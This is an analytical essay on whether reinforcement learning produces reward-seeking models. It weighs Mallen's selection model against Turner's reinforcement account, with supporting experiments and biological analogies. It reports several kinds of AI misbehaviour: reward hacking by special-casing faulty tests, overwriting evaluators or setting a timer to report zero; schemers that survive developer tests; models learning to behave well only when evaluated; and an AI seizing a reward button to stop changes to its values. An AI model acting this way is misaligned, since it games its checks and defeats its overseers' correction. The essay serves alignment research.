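The developer's preferred motivation is missing from this list because real rewards contain mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 tests check for the wrong answer. A model that writes the code its developer wants passes 95, while a model that does whatever passes the tests passes all 100. Training then selects against the intended motivation, and does so more strongly as the number of mistakes grows.

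Developers can close this gap by correcting the tests or by changing the instructions used in training so that they permit whatever earns reward, which researchers call inoculation prompting. A model that follows instructions then earns the full reward too.

Training can still produce the intended motivation even if it is less fit. That motivation may have a high prior, since pretraining text is full of helpful people and developers write documents describing how the model should behave. Training also stops well short of the best possible score. A low reward might also change what a model believes rather than what it wants. For example, an agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer might come to believe that its developers wanted hard-coded answers. It would stop hard-coding if the developers convinced it otherwise, unlike an agent that simply wanted to pass the tests.

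### The second round of selection

Developers do not release every model they train. They test, inspect and talk to candidates, and sometimes change the training and start again. In Mallen's model, a pattern that earned high reward can also lose influence this way, because it has no effect on the world if the developer discards the AI that learned it.

Mallen describes "honest tests", in which a developer truthfully offers a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows that its developers may retrain it as a result. A model that cares about being deployed refuses, and so does a model with the intended motivation. A reward-seeker may also refuse if it doesn't trust the offer, so the test's reliability depends on the developer's reputation for honesty.

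In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate models, 70 have the intended motivation, 25 are reward-seekers and 5 are schemers. If testing catches 80 per cent of the reward-seekers and 20 per cent of the schemers, 70 intended models, 5 reward-seekers and 4 schemers remain. The share of misaligned models falls from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent, but schemers rise from one in six of the misaligned models to almost half.

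Redwood Research warns that removing the reward-seekers that developers can spot may leave models that seek influence more patiently. If developers keep adjusting training until a model passes their tests, they may also train it to recognise evaluations and behave well in them. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Choosing between finished models is closer to ordinary selection than gradient descent is, since the developer has several variants and keeps some of them. It is also far less precise, because a developer may make only a few dozen decisions about which version to keep, while a training run makes a huge number of small updates.

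### What the objective cannot single out

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes a stronger conclusion than Mallen's, that training will produce reward optimisers. Turner calls a model a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward when it could either get the reward or finish the task, but not both. The argument Turner disputes goes as follows.

1. Training selects models for high reward.
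2. If a process selects for something, its products will optimise for that thing.
3. Therefore, trained models will optimise for reward.

Turner accepts the first premise but denies the second. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, their success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives), yet people use contraception. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, and the argument is invalid without it.

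The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that it is technically wrong to say evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. If so, Turner can't use human evolution as a counterexample, but can use CoinRun instead, where training rewarded an agent for reaching coins and produced an agent that ignores them.

A counterexample shows that a claim is not always true, but the claim may still usually be true. Turner therefore adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that correlates with reward in training. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

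The same reasoning would support goals that nobody expects. A model that seeks human approval until next year, and then cares only about making cheese, earns exactly as much reward this year as a model that always seeks approval. Most people would reply that the cheese goal is more complicated. Turner thinks that reply is reasonable, but it relies on the learner's inductive bias, rather than reward, to rule the goal out. An argument from reward alone "proves too much", since it supports every goal that fits the training record.

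The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1980s distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" clears up part of this. Sober described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection for smallness, because their size got them there. Painting the small balls blue would not change which ones fell through.

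In CoinRun, going right and touching the coin both helped cause the reward, so there was selection *for* both. There was only selection *of* ignoring the coin's position, which brought no reward but accompanied the habit of going right because no training level penalised it. In Turner's example, there is likewise selection *for* reaching the goal but only selection *of* an interest in red, since a blue goal would have produced the same reward.

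Sober's distinction therefore corrects Turner's wording, but it does not support the conclusion that Turner disputes. Knowing that the balls were sorted by size does not change the colour of those at the bottom. Similarly, knowing that the agent was rewarded for touching the coin does not reveal whether it follows the coin or simply moves in a fixed direction. An explanation by selection can be right about why an agent reached the coin in training without helping to predict where it will go when the coin is moved.

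Turner's argument is weaker when reward in training doesn't coincide with the things that usually accompany it, such as finishing the task. If a test is faulty, finishing the task and getting the reward require different actions. A reward-seeking pattern then gets more reward than a task-finishing one, so training selects for something closer to reward-seeking. But a narrow motive to pass tests would get just as much reward, and training would need a wider variety of grading mistakes to separate that motive from a general interest in reward.

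### From "this would score well" to "training will produce this"

Another of Turner's complaints concerns how training gets from one policy to another. A gunsmith who knows about natural selection but has hardly ever seen an animal might reason that wolves with sniper rifles would be far fitter than wolves without them, and conclude that wolves will eventually evolve rifles. Rifles would make wolves fitter, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle, and the gunsmith cannot learn that from fitness alone.

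Ringer accepts the distinction between a model that would score highly and one that gradient descent is likely to reach. Ringer uses "selection pressure" towards a model to mean that it would score highly, and treats whether gradient descent is likely to reach it as an open question. But it is easy to start using the phrase to mean that gradient descent is likely to reach the model.

Whether training leads a neural network to a policy depends as much on the rewards of the intermediate policies as on the reward of the final one. A model that lies skilfully might get more approval from raters than an honest model does, while one that lies clumsily gets much less. If every route from honesty to skilled lying passes through clumsy lying, small steps that each raise the reward will not turn an honest model into a skilled liar.

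Philosophers of social science had a similar dispute in the 1970s and 1980s. G. A. Cohen defended Marx's theory of history, which he read as saying that a society has certain property relations because they help its productive powers grow. Jon Elster replied that many practices help somebody by accident, so a benefit explains a practice only if there is a feedback mechanism through which the benefit keeps the practice going.

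Cohen answered that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know the mechanism. If societies acquire a certain structure whenever it would help production, the fact that it would help seems to be part of the reason they acquire it. Naturalists before Darwin could likewise reasonably believe that animals have useful organs because the organs are useful. Elster objected that a third factor might produce both the structure and the conditions in which it helps.

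Gradient updates satisfy both philosophers when the changes to the weights are small. The slope for a weight describes how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, which is the kind of fact Cohen relied on. The optimiser then changes the weight according to that slope, which provides a mechanism, as Elster demanded, and few explanations in social science have one this explicit.

The mechanism supports only some of the claims that people base on it. The claim that a chatbot agrees with users because agreement raised its reward meets Elster's demand if some sampled responses agreed, others did not, and the ones that agreed scored higher. The claim that a model seeks reward because a perfect reward-seeker would score best does not meet it. Someone would still have to show that a path of small changes led to reward-seeking and that updates followed it. If many training runs with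 exploitable rewards ended in reward-seeking and similar runs without them did not, that would be Cohen's kind of evidence, and it would support the claim even before anyone traced the path.

### What selectionists say in reply

Defenders of selection think Turner demands too much of their argument. If one model gets a lower loss than another, they say, that is already a strong reason to expect gradient descent to produce it, and anyone who disagrees should explain what would prevent this. They point out that gradient descent gets language models to learn the meanings of words, which should be surprising by Turner's reasoning, since early in training the models track little more than which words occur together.

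Turner answers that this gives a reason why something should happen but doesn't say how. Turner also thinks the comparison is unfair, because text prediction gives the model the right next word on every example, whereas reinforcement learning gives it feedback only on what it tried. But Turner concedes that if variants of an agent already differ in some trait, that variation shows that some mechanism affects the trait, and one can reason about selection without knowing what the mechanism is.

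Mallen can reply that the model treats both fitness and the prior as large influences on the result, so the fittest pattern may not win. But a model with both parts can explain any result. A reward-seeker would count as evidence that fitness matters, and an agent that never learned to cheat would count as evidence that the prior matters. The prior is useful only if researchers can measure it in some agents and use it to predict how others will behave.

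Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Most of these choices had never come up in training.

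Their method represents each object by a list of its features, $\phi$, and simulates how training would attach value to those features if it were raising reward. A table $S$, which they estimated from the data, says how readily training attaches value to each feature and how much one feature spills over into another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal $\phi$, the predicted value of any other object $\phi'$ is

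$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{\mathsf T} \phi}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that limits how strongly the agent comes to value its goal. If $S$ treated all features alike, an agent trained on red crosses would value a blue cross and a red ring equally, at half the value of a red cross. In fact the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. The reward cannot explain that preference, since every rewarded object was both red and a cross. It has to come from $S$, which here plays the part of Mallen's prior.

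The method used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted them using only agents with one round of training, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last round did worse, because preferences from the first round persisted. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full method, although order clearly mattered in some individual cases.

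This is good evidence that reward and a measured prior can together predict behaviour outside training, at least for small agents in simple mazes. But the prior may not carry over to other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. Both teams used the same training algorithm, so the difference probably comes from the networks or the images.

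Selection can also explain a motive that later becomes useless. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agents often kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for the same habit by counting the keys an agent carried in levels with at most three reachable chests, where any keys beyond three were useless. Agents that scored badly tended to carry more keys, so their low scores came from competently pursuing the wrong goal rather than from general incompetence.

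### Where Mallen expects the model to fail

The behavioral selection model's graph describes one typical episode, as if a pattern had the same consequences throughout training. Mallen acknowledges that the model would not be very helpful if each update depended heavily on the patterns already present, and finds this sort of path dependence "somewhat plausible". For example, an agent might try a cheat early on, get caught a few times and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward.

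Some objections concern what counts as selection. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that developers now shape motives largely through text, for example by training a model on documents about its own character. Mallen replied that the graph can include any process, not only reward, that gives patterns influence. That is true, but the wider the definition of selection, the less it helps predict which behaviours will appear. Another reader argued that speed should count as part of fitness, not the prior, because slowness can matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen agreed for cases where developers penalise long answers, but not for reasoning inside the network, where the fixed number of layers limits what the model can compute regardless of the reward.

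The behavioral selection model's most serious omission is an AI's reflection on its own goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that this reflection might be the main cause of the AI's motivations. It also expects AI systems to influence one another's motives once they can share memories and stay coherent for longer, much as culture shapes human motives that ancestral selection does not explain. A simpler problem is that "influence after release" has no single value if the AI keeps learning after release. Mallen solves this by choosing a particular time and drawing the graph for it.

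## Past reinforcement as the explanation

According to the reinforcement explanation, a model has a behaviour because it did something similar during training and the updates strengthened the computations responsible. Every term in the policy-gradient update comes from a rollout that the model produced, so one could in principle explain how reinforcement learning changed a weight by listing the rollouts that moved it. Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm has this form, and most reinforcement-learning algorithms developers use on chatbots are variations on it.

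### Reward as an updater of cognition

Turner made the best-known case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which implies something an agent enjoys and wants, with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does in training. Turner concludes that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that value their reward signal above everything else, and that a reward function should not be read as a statement of how good each outcome is. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that made it pick up rubbish, and developers should choose rewards with that effect in mind.

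In Turner's main example, you go out for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in your brain, which triggers credit assignment. This process identifies the earlier thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. They might include "the pizza shop is nearby", the expectation of a fun evening and the routine for taking out your wallet. None of them is about reward, so you become keener on evenings like this one rather than on reward itself. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions could lead you to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner thinks some people are partly like this, but that reward is rarely anyone's main motive.

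In the second example, a trainer presses a button to trigger an update each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen rules like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera view, grab it". Turner questions why the AI would seize the button once it learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but no past update has strengthened decisions made for the sake of being updated. An AI that cares about putting rubbish away even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would make the AI care about buttons instead. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, notes that the AI might still want control of the button to stop people changing its values, which would be a way of seeking power rather than reward.

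Both examples depend on what the agent was thinking when the reward arrived, which Turner has to assume. Turner argued that nobody expects an AI working in a blue room to start putting rubbish away for the sake of blue walls, and that there is no more reason to expect it to think about reward early on. There is a reason to expect such thoughts in a language model, as Turner later accepted.

### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

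Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and theorems appear to support this description by guaranteeing that certain algorithms reach the best possible policy under the right conditions. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state the agent could be in, and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states. A large reward raises the estimates for nearby states first, then for states farther away, until the agent heads for the reward from wherever it starts.

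Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the theorems applied to people, everyone's learning algorithm would eventually make them travel there and take it. People can avoid this because they don't have to try everything, whereas the theorems assume that the algorithm explores every state and action. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A chatbot could not try everything even if that were safe, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens.

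This shows that a theorem about optimal policies does not guarantee a reward-seeking model. Such a model may still be likely, because an agent can also work out the consequences of actions it has never tried, as some people do when they first travel abroad for drugs.

### A best behaviour that training misses

A small example shows how far practice can be from the theorems. Suppose a policy chooses between three behaviours. Each behaviour $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

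$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The average reward is $\bar R = \sum_j p_j R_j$, and the average policy-gradient push on each score works out as

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R).$$

With the following values, the average reward is 0.53.

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Average push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | −0.027 |
| B | 10% | 0.8 | +0.027 |
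| C | one in a billion | 1.0 | +0.00000000047 |

C is the best behaviour and has the largest advantage, but the push on its score is nearly 60 million times smaller than the push on B's. Training therefore moves the policy from A to B.

If training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and each small update exactly follows the average, B reaches 99 per cent after about 200 units. By then C is only about a third as likely as it was at the start, because B's score has risen and C's has hardly moved. C eventually wins, but only after roughly $10^{17}$ units.

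Real training also relies on samples. C starts with a probability of one in a billion, so the chance that it appears in a million rollouts is about one in a thousand. If it does appear, a single update with a learning rate of 1 raises its probability to a little over two in a billion.

Someone who ranked the three behaviours by reward would wrongly predict C. A selectionist who looked at the slope would predict B, as would someone using the reinforcement account. The two accounts lead to different predictions only when someone reasons from the reward of a finished policy and ignores how often the model would sample it.

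The example gives each behaviour its own score, whereas behaviours in a neural network share weights. If C resembles B, rewarding B can make C more likely before the model has ever tried it. Turner gives a similar example. Suppose you already run from wolves, and you meet a bear and become afraid. An update could teach you to run from large furry animals in general, because it can build on concepts you already have. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but revised this in November 2022 because updates can do more than strengthen existing computations.

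The same formula shows why a behaviour's starting frequency matters even when a rival is just as good. Suppose a model gives one good answer 60 per cent of the time, another equally good answer 30 per cent of the time, and a bad answer otherwise. The good answers earn 1 and the bad one earns 0. The average pushes are then +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, so the more common good answer gains twice as much as the other. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when many solutions are about equally good, maximising expected reward causes collapse onto a few of them. They consider the usual explanation, too little exploration, incomplete. In such cases, differences in reward don't explain why one behaviour prevailed, but the history of sampling can. That history begins with the base model's habits, which reinforcement does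 not explain.

### How an early penalty can stop a behaviour

Training is path-dependent if its result depends on the order of earlier updates as well as on the objective. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. At first both words are equally likely, and the baseline is zero. After each attempt, the update adds the advantage, which is the reward minus the current baseline, to the score of the word the model chose. The baseline then moves to the reward just received.

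If the model tries "wedding" first, that word has an advantage of 1 and the baseline rises to 1. When the model then tries "party", the advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model ends up saying "wedding" 82 per cent of the time. If it tries "party" first, the advantages are 0.5 for "party" and then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "wedding", so the two words stay equally likely. The order in which the model tries the words changes its final policy, even though the words and rewards are the same.

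Now suppose that "party at Chuck E. Cheese", a chain of children's restaurants, earns 2. The model has to say "party" first to earn it. If the model says "wedding" and then mentions an ordinary party, the penalty makes it less likely to start the phrase that would earn the most. A few more ordinary parties could make the word so rare that the model never reaches the better ending. An ordinary party is penalised because its reward, which hasn't changed and was never negative, is now below the expected reward.

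The baseline in this example fluctuates more than usual. Common methods compare each answer with several others to the same prompt, so the order of answers within that group doesn't matter. The risk remains, though, because an ordinary party still scores below the average and becomes rarer.

Turner and Einhorn also tried a different rule, which gives each action its own baseline. In the example, each word's score stops rising once it equals that word's reward, and the model settles at saying "wedding" about 62 per cent of the time. They tested the rule on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player either cooperates or defects. With PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the model immediately learned to alternate between the two moves, which was the best strategy. With the new rule, it learned mixed strategies that varied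 from trial to trial and may have been drifting towards pure chance.

PPO's quick success shows that path dependence has limits. With only two possible moves, the model could easily try both, and it learned the best strategy. Past reinforcement should matter more when a good behaviour is rare or only appears after several steps that score badly.

### Which computations get the credit

If an update strengthens the thinking behind a rewarded answer, a model could learn a bad habit from good answers. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test. The model could pass that test only by "hacking", meaning writing a special case for it. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model hacked 28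 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, which they checked with another model and by hand, leaving 146 examples.

The model was fine-tuned on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. It then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every answer in its training data was honest. The same training with the prompt left in reduced hacking. The likely cause is the written reasoning that came before the answers. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. The model had learned to think about passing tests where it previously would not have.

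Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same data to check whether the cause was a hidden quirk of GPT-4o-mini's text. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. For every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. The experiment used fine-tuning on filtered answers, which resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for the rest. A comparison model trained on the answers without the reasoning would make the experiment more convincing, and the researchers agree that this would be valuable.

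One reader of the experiment pointed out that it supports a narrower claim than Turner's. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so training on that output directly increases the likelihood of the reasoning. Turner's claim also covers the network's internal computation. An update changes whichever weights would most easily make the same tokens more likely, and those may not be the weights that produced them. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user because it has worked out that the user is right, but the update might instead strengthen a tendency to copy the user.

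The reinforcement account has a gap, because rollouts show what the model did but not which computation an update strengthens, and that depends partly on the network's structure. Turner acknowledges in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that the claim about reinforcing existing thoughts is ultimately about how updates depend on the current weights. To say which motive an update will install, the reinforcement account therefore needs something like the efficiency explanation's account of how hard each motive is to learn.

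### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were frequently exploiting faulty tests, and people asked Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean either specification gaming or trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replied that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, which the 2022 essay did not rule out.

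Turner has withdrawn one argument against reward becoming an agent's main goal. The argument was that a motive must appear early in reinforcement learning to become the main goal, and that an agent has not yet learned about reward at that stage. Similarly, people come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Turner had pictured a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore have thoughts about reward from the first rollout, and updates can strengthen them.

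Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason. A model may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs want reward, and seek it once it sees itself as one. Developers could probably also produce the motive on purpose by telling a model to prioritise reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model that puts reward first.

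The withdrawn argument matters more than Turner suggests in his summary. In the rubbish example, the AI ignores the button because past updates strengthened only thoughts about rubbish. If the AI was also thinking about reward all along, and those thoughts often came before successful actions, then by the same reasoning it should become interested in the button. The 2022 essay had already noted that training on many kinds of task might favour such thoughts, since a motive to get reward, unlike one specific to mazes, could help with both mazes and sonnets.

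The essay's conceptual claims still hold, in that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seekers by definition and a reward function does not automatically describe what the trained model values. Some alignment researchers replied that they had known this for years, but Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still argued in a talk that trained policies maximise reward by default. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later added that its main point is compatible with models that seek reward, and that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

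The prediction that trained models won't mainly pursue reward is less secure. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. But a model can also pursue reward without touching the reward function, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably for that. The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. One reader mentioned an AI that was asked to make a program run faster and changed the timer to report zero. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or supplies its input.

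### Algorithms that aim at reward

Turner's essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy using sampled rewards and do not plan ahead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that many other algorithms do optimise reward. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest predicted reward. If you tell such an agent that the reward has moved, it can change its behaviour immediately, while an agent acting from habit needs more trial and error.

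Some agents also choose actions using a value function, which estimates the reward still to come, so reward plays a direct part in their decisions. PPO uses a value function too, but only to calculate the baseline during training, and the finished policy chooses actions without it.

Gwern and Turner disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Gwern says the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program would reach the ends of games and choose moves by who wins, which is what its reward measures. As evidence, Gwern points out that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, and don't favour captures that don't help them win.

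Turner replies that the network's judgements come from past reinforcement and might track something that was only correlated with reward. If most of AlphaZero's skill came from searching directly for reward, Turner would agree that reward was its target, as it is for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser. The two sides therefore agree about the extreme cases but disagree about how much of AlphaZero's skill comes from search. AlphaZero's play can't show whether it aims at reward or at winning, because the two are the same in Go.

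Gwern's other objection is more damaging, because it applies to policy gradients themselves. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. But a network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input and trains while the reward keeps moving, learns to switch levers after about five failures. It does this even when its weights no longer change. Here an algorithm that only strengthens past behaviour has strengthened a method of finding reward.

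The lever network shows that model-free training can produce a reward-seeking policy. It helped that the network could see its rewards and that the right answer kept changing, which made the rewards useful to follow. A coding agent that reads its own test results is in a similar position. Reinforcement still produced the lever network, so the example counts against Turner's prediction about what training will produce, but not against the account of how updates work.

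Developers can also add a search for reward after training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system as a whole then optimises the reward model's score, even if the language model inside it does not. Gwern notes that developers can also do the opposite, by training a habitual policy to copy a planner that uses more compute. Knowing the training algorithm is therefore not enough to tell whether a system pursues reward.

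### Whether a history of updates predicts anything

Reinforcement explains a model's behaviour only if we can use it to predict which change to the rollouts will change the result. Without such a prediction, someone can say of any behaviour, after training, that past updates must have strengthened it.

Azarbal and colleagues' experiment partly achieves this, since Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour. Turner counts the result as a success for the reinforcement view, but admits that the original prediction was not very precise. Other readers objected that researchers had long worried about models scoring well for the wrong reasons, and that anyone who thought carefully about policy gradients might have expected the outcome. One reader gave Turner credit mainly for coming up with an experiment worth running.

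*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes a later method that uses the same idea to prevent misbehaviour. The model generates responses from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained as if it had written them in reply to prompts that permit it. The reward stays the same. The method prevents models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate them or become sycophantic. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the responses came from a prompt that encouraged hacking, and the model learned to hack more. An account based only on which answers earn reward would not predict either result. The reinforcement account predicts both, because it holds that the effect of an update depends on what the model was doing, and in what context, when the update came.

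It is less clear how much the order of updates matters. One reader proposed continuing Azarbal and colleagues' training with ordinary reinforcement learning, while still removing every hacked answer. If the model kept hacking, that would be evidence of path dependence. If the hacking faded, the early updates would matter less than the objective and the network's inductive bias. For Brown and Young's maze agents, ignoring the order of the training rounds made predictions of behaviour only slightly worse, which suggests that strong path dependence is not the rule.

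## How far training resembles natural selection, breeding and conditioning

People on every side of this dispute use biological analogies. Ringer likens training to breeding dogs, Mallen borrows the word "fitness" from evolutionary biology, and Turner uses human evolution as a counterexample. Such an analogy supports a conclusion about AI only if training shares the features that produced the result in biology. Training and natural selection share some mathematics, but this supports fewer conclusions about AI than people often assume.

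### An equation that fits both

In 1970 George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, found a way to split any change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \operatorname{Cov}(w,\theta) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is an individual's value for the trait and $w$ is its relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term is the covariance of $\theta$ and $w$, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' relative fitness.

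Suppose half of a breeder's dogs obey 20 per cent of commands and the other half obey 60 per cent, so the average is 40 per cent. The more obedient half leave three times as many puppies as the rest. If each puppy is exactly as obedient as its parent, the average rises to 50 per cent. If each puppy is 5 points less obedient than its parent, the average rises only to 45 per cent. The covariance term is 10 points in both cases, while the second term is zero in the first case and minus 5 points in the second.

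The biologist Steven Frank starts from Price's equation and arrives at a form that also covers gradient descent. As Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it, each change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far a given force moves the parameters. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers other systematic influences on the parameters, such as weight decay, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise.

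Price's first term is a covariance, which equals a slope multiplied by a variance. In Frank's terms, the slope of fitness with respect to the trait is the force, and the trait's variance in the population is the metric. If every dog is equally obedient, the variance is zero and selection cannot change obedience. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope becomes the ordinary gradient, and something else has to serve as the metric. Plain gradient descent uses the same metric for every weight, while the optimiser Adam gives each weight its own, based on its recent gradients.

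Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, "simply a notational partition of change", rather than an empirical hypothesis. Almost any process that improves something will fit it, so training's fit is no evidence that training will repeat a particular result of evolution.

The metric alone can change the outcome. In the earlier example, a policy chooses between behaviours A, B and C, with rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and C starts at a probability of one in a billion. Policy-gradient training needed roughly $10^{17}$ units of time to reach C, because the push on each behaviour's score was proportional to its probability. Suppose instead that the behaviours are variants in a huge population, and each variant's share $p_i$ changes at the rate $p_i(R_i - \bar R)$, as in standard models of natural selection. A rare variant then grows by the same percentage as a common one with the same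 reward. With the same rewards and starting shares as before, C overtakes B after about 92 units and makes up 99 per cent of the population after about 115, provided the population is large enough to contain C at the start.

### When selection takes gradient steps

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, worked out when a simple kind of natural selection takes the same steps as gradient descent on average. In the simplest version, an organism's genome is a list of numbers, and the organism splits into an exact copy and a copy with a small random mutation $\varepsilon$. One of the two survives, and the fitter one has the better chance. For very small mutations, the mutant's chance of surviving is about $\tfrac12 + k\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f$, where $f$ is fitness and $k$ measures how strongly fitness affects survival. The average change is then

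$$\operatorname{E}\!\left[\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 + k\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f\right)\right] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla f,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutation in each direction. Opposite mutations are equally likely, so the $\tfrac12$ contributes nothing on average. What remains points along the gradient.

The result requires a fixed fitness function, a genome made of a fixed number of continuous values, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in all directions. This version leaves out sex and other ways of mixing genes, and allows only one mutation to spread at a time. Sourbut also has a version with a large population that exchanges genes, but its members must all eventually mix, so new species can't form.

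Real organisms don't meet most of these conditions. DNA comes in discrete units, and an organism's fitness often depends on what others do. When a trait helps an organism only while it is rare, several types can coexist indefinitely.

One critic objected that Sourbut's proof covers only the average step of gradient descent. Training usually calculates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the steps are noisy, and the noise has a pattern. If the slopes for two weights rise and fall together from one example to the next but average zero over the whole dataset, training will move the two weights together at random, whereas in Sourbut's simplest model they drift independently. Sourbut accepts that the proof does not cover the distribution of the noise, but thinks this matters little for the conclusions people draw from evolution.

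The average is enough to show that both processes tend to climb, but not to predict which other behaviours will change when training changes one. That depends on which weights change together.

### What the population is

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in fitness. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't require DNA or even living things. But applying them to training requires deciding what the individuals are.

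Rollouts vary and earn different rewards, but they have no offspring. The algorithm uses each rollout to update the weights and then discards it. The updated weights may produce similar responses later, which is a loose kind of heredity. A rollout with a below-average reward pushes the weights away from behaviour like its own, whereas an unfit animal only leaves few descendants.

Cognitive patterns fit better, since they vary in their effects and gain or lose influence as a result. They don't reproduce either, but that may not matter. On a common view in philosophy of biology, a trait's function is whatever natural selection selected it for. The philosopher Justin Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that a thing can get a function without reproducing, if it lasts longer than its rivals in a population because of something it does.

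Garson's main example is synapses, the connections between brain cells. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so disuse alone can't explain the loss of responses to the covered eye. Neuroscientists inferred that active connections drive out inactive ones. The surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived.

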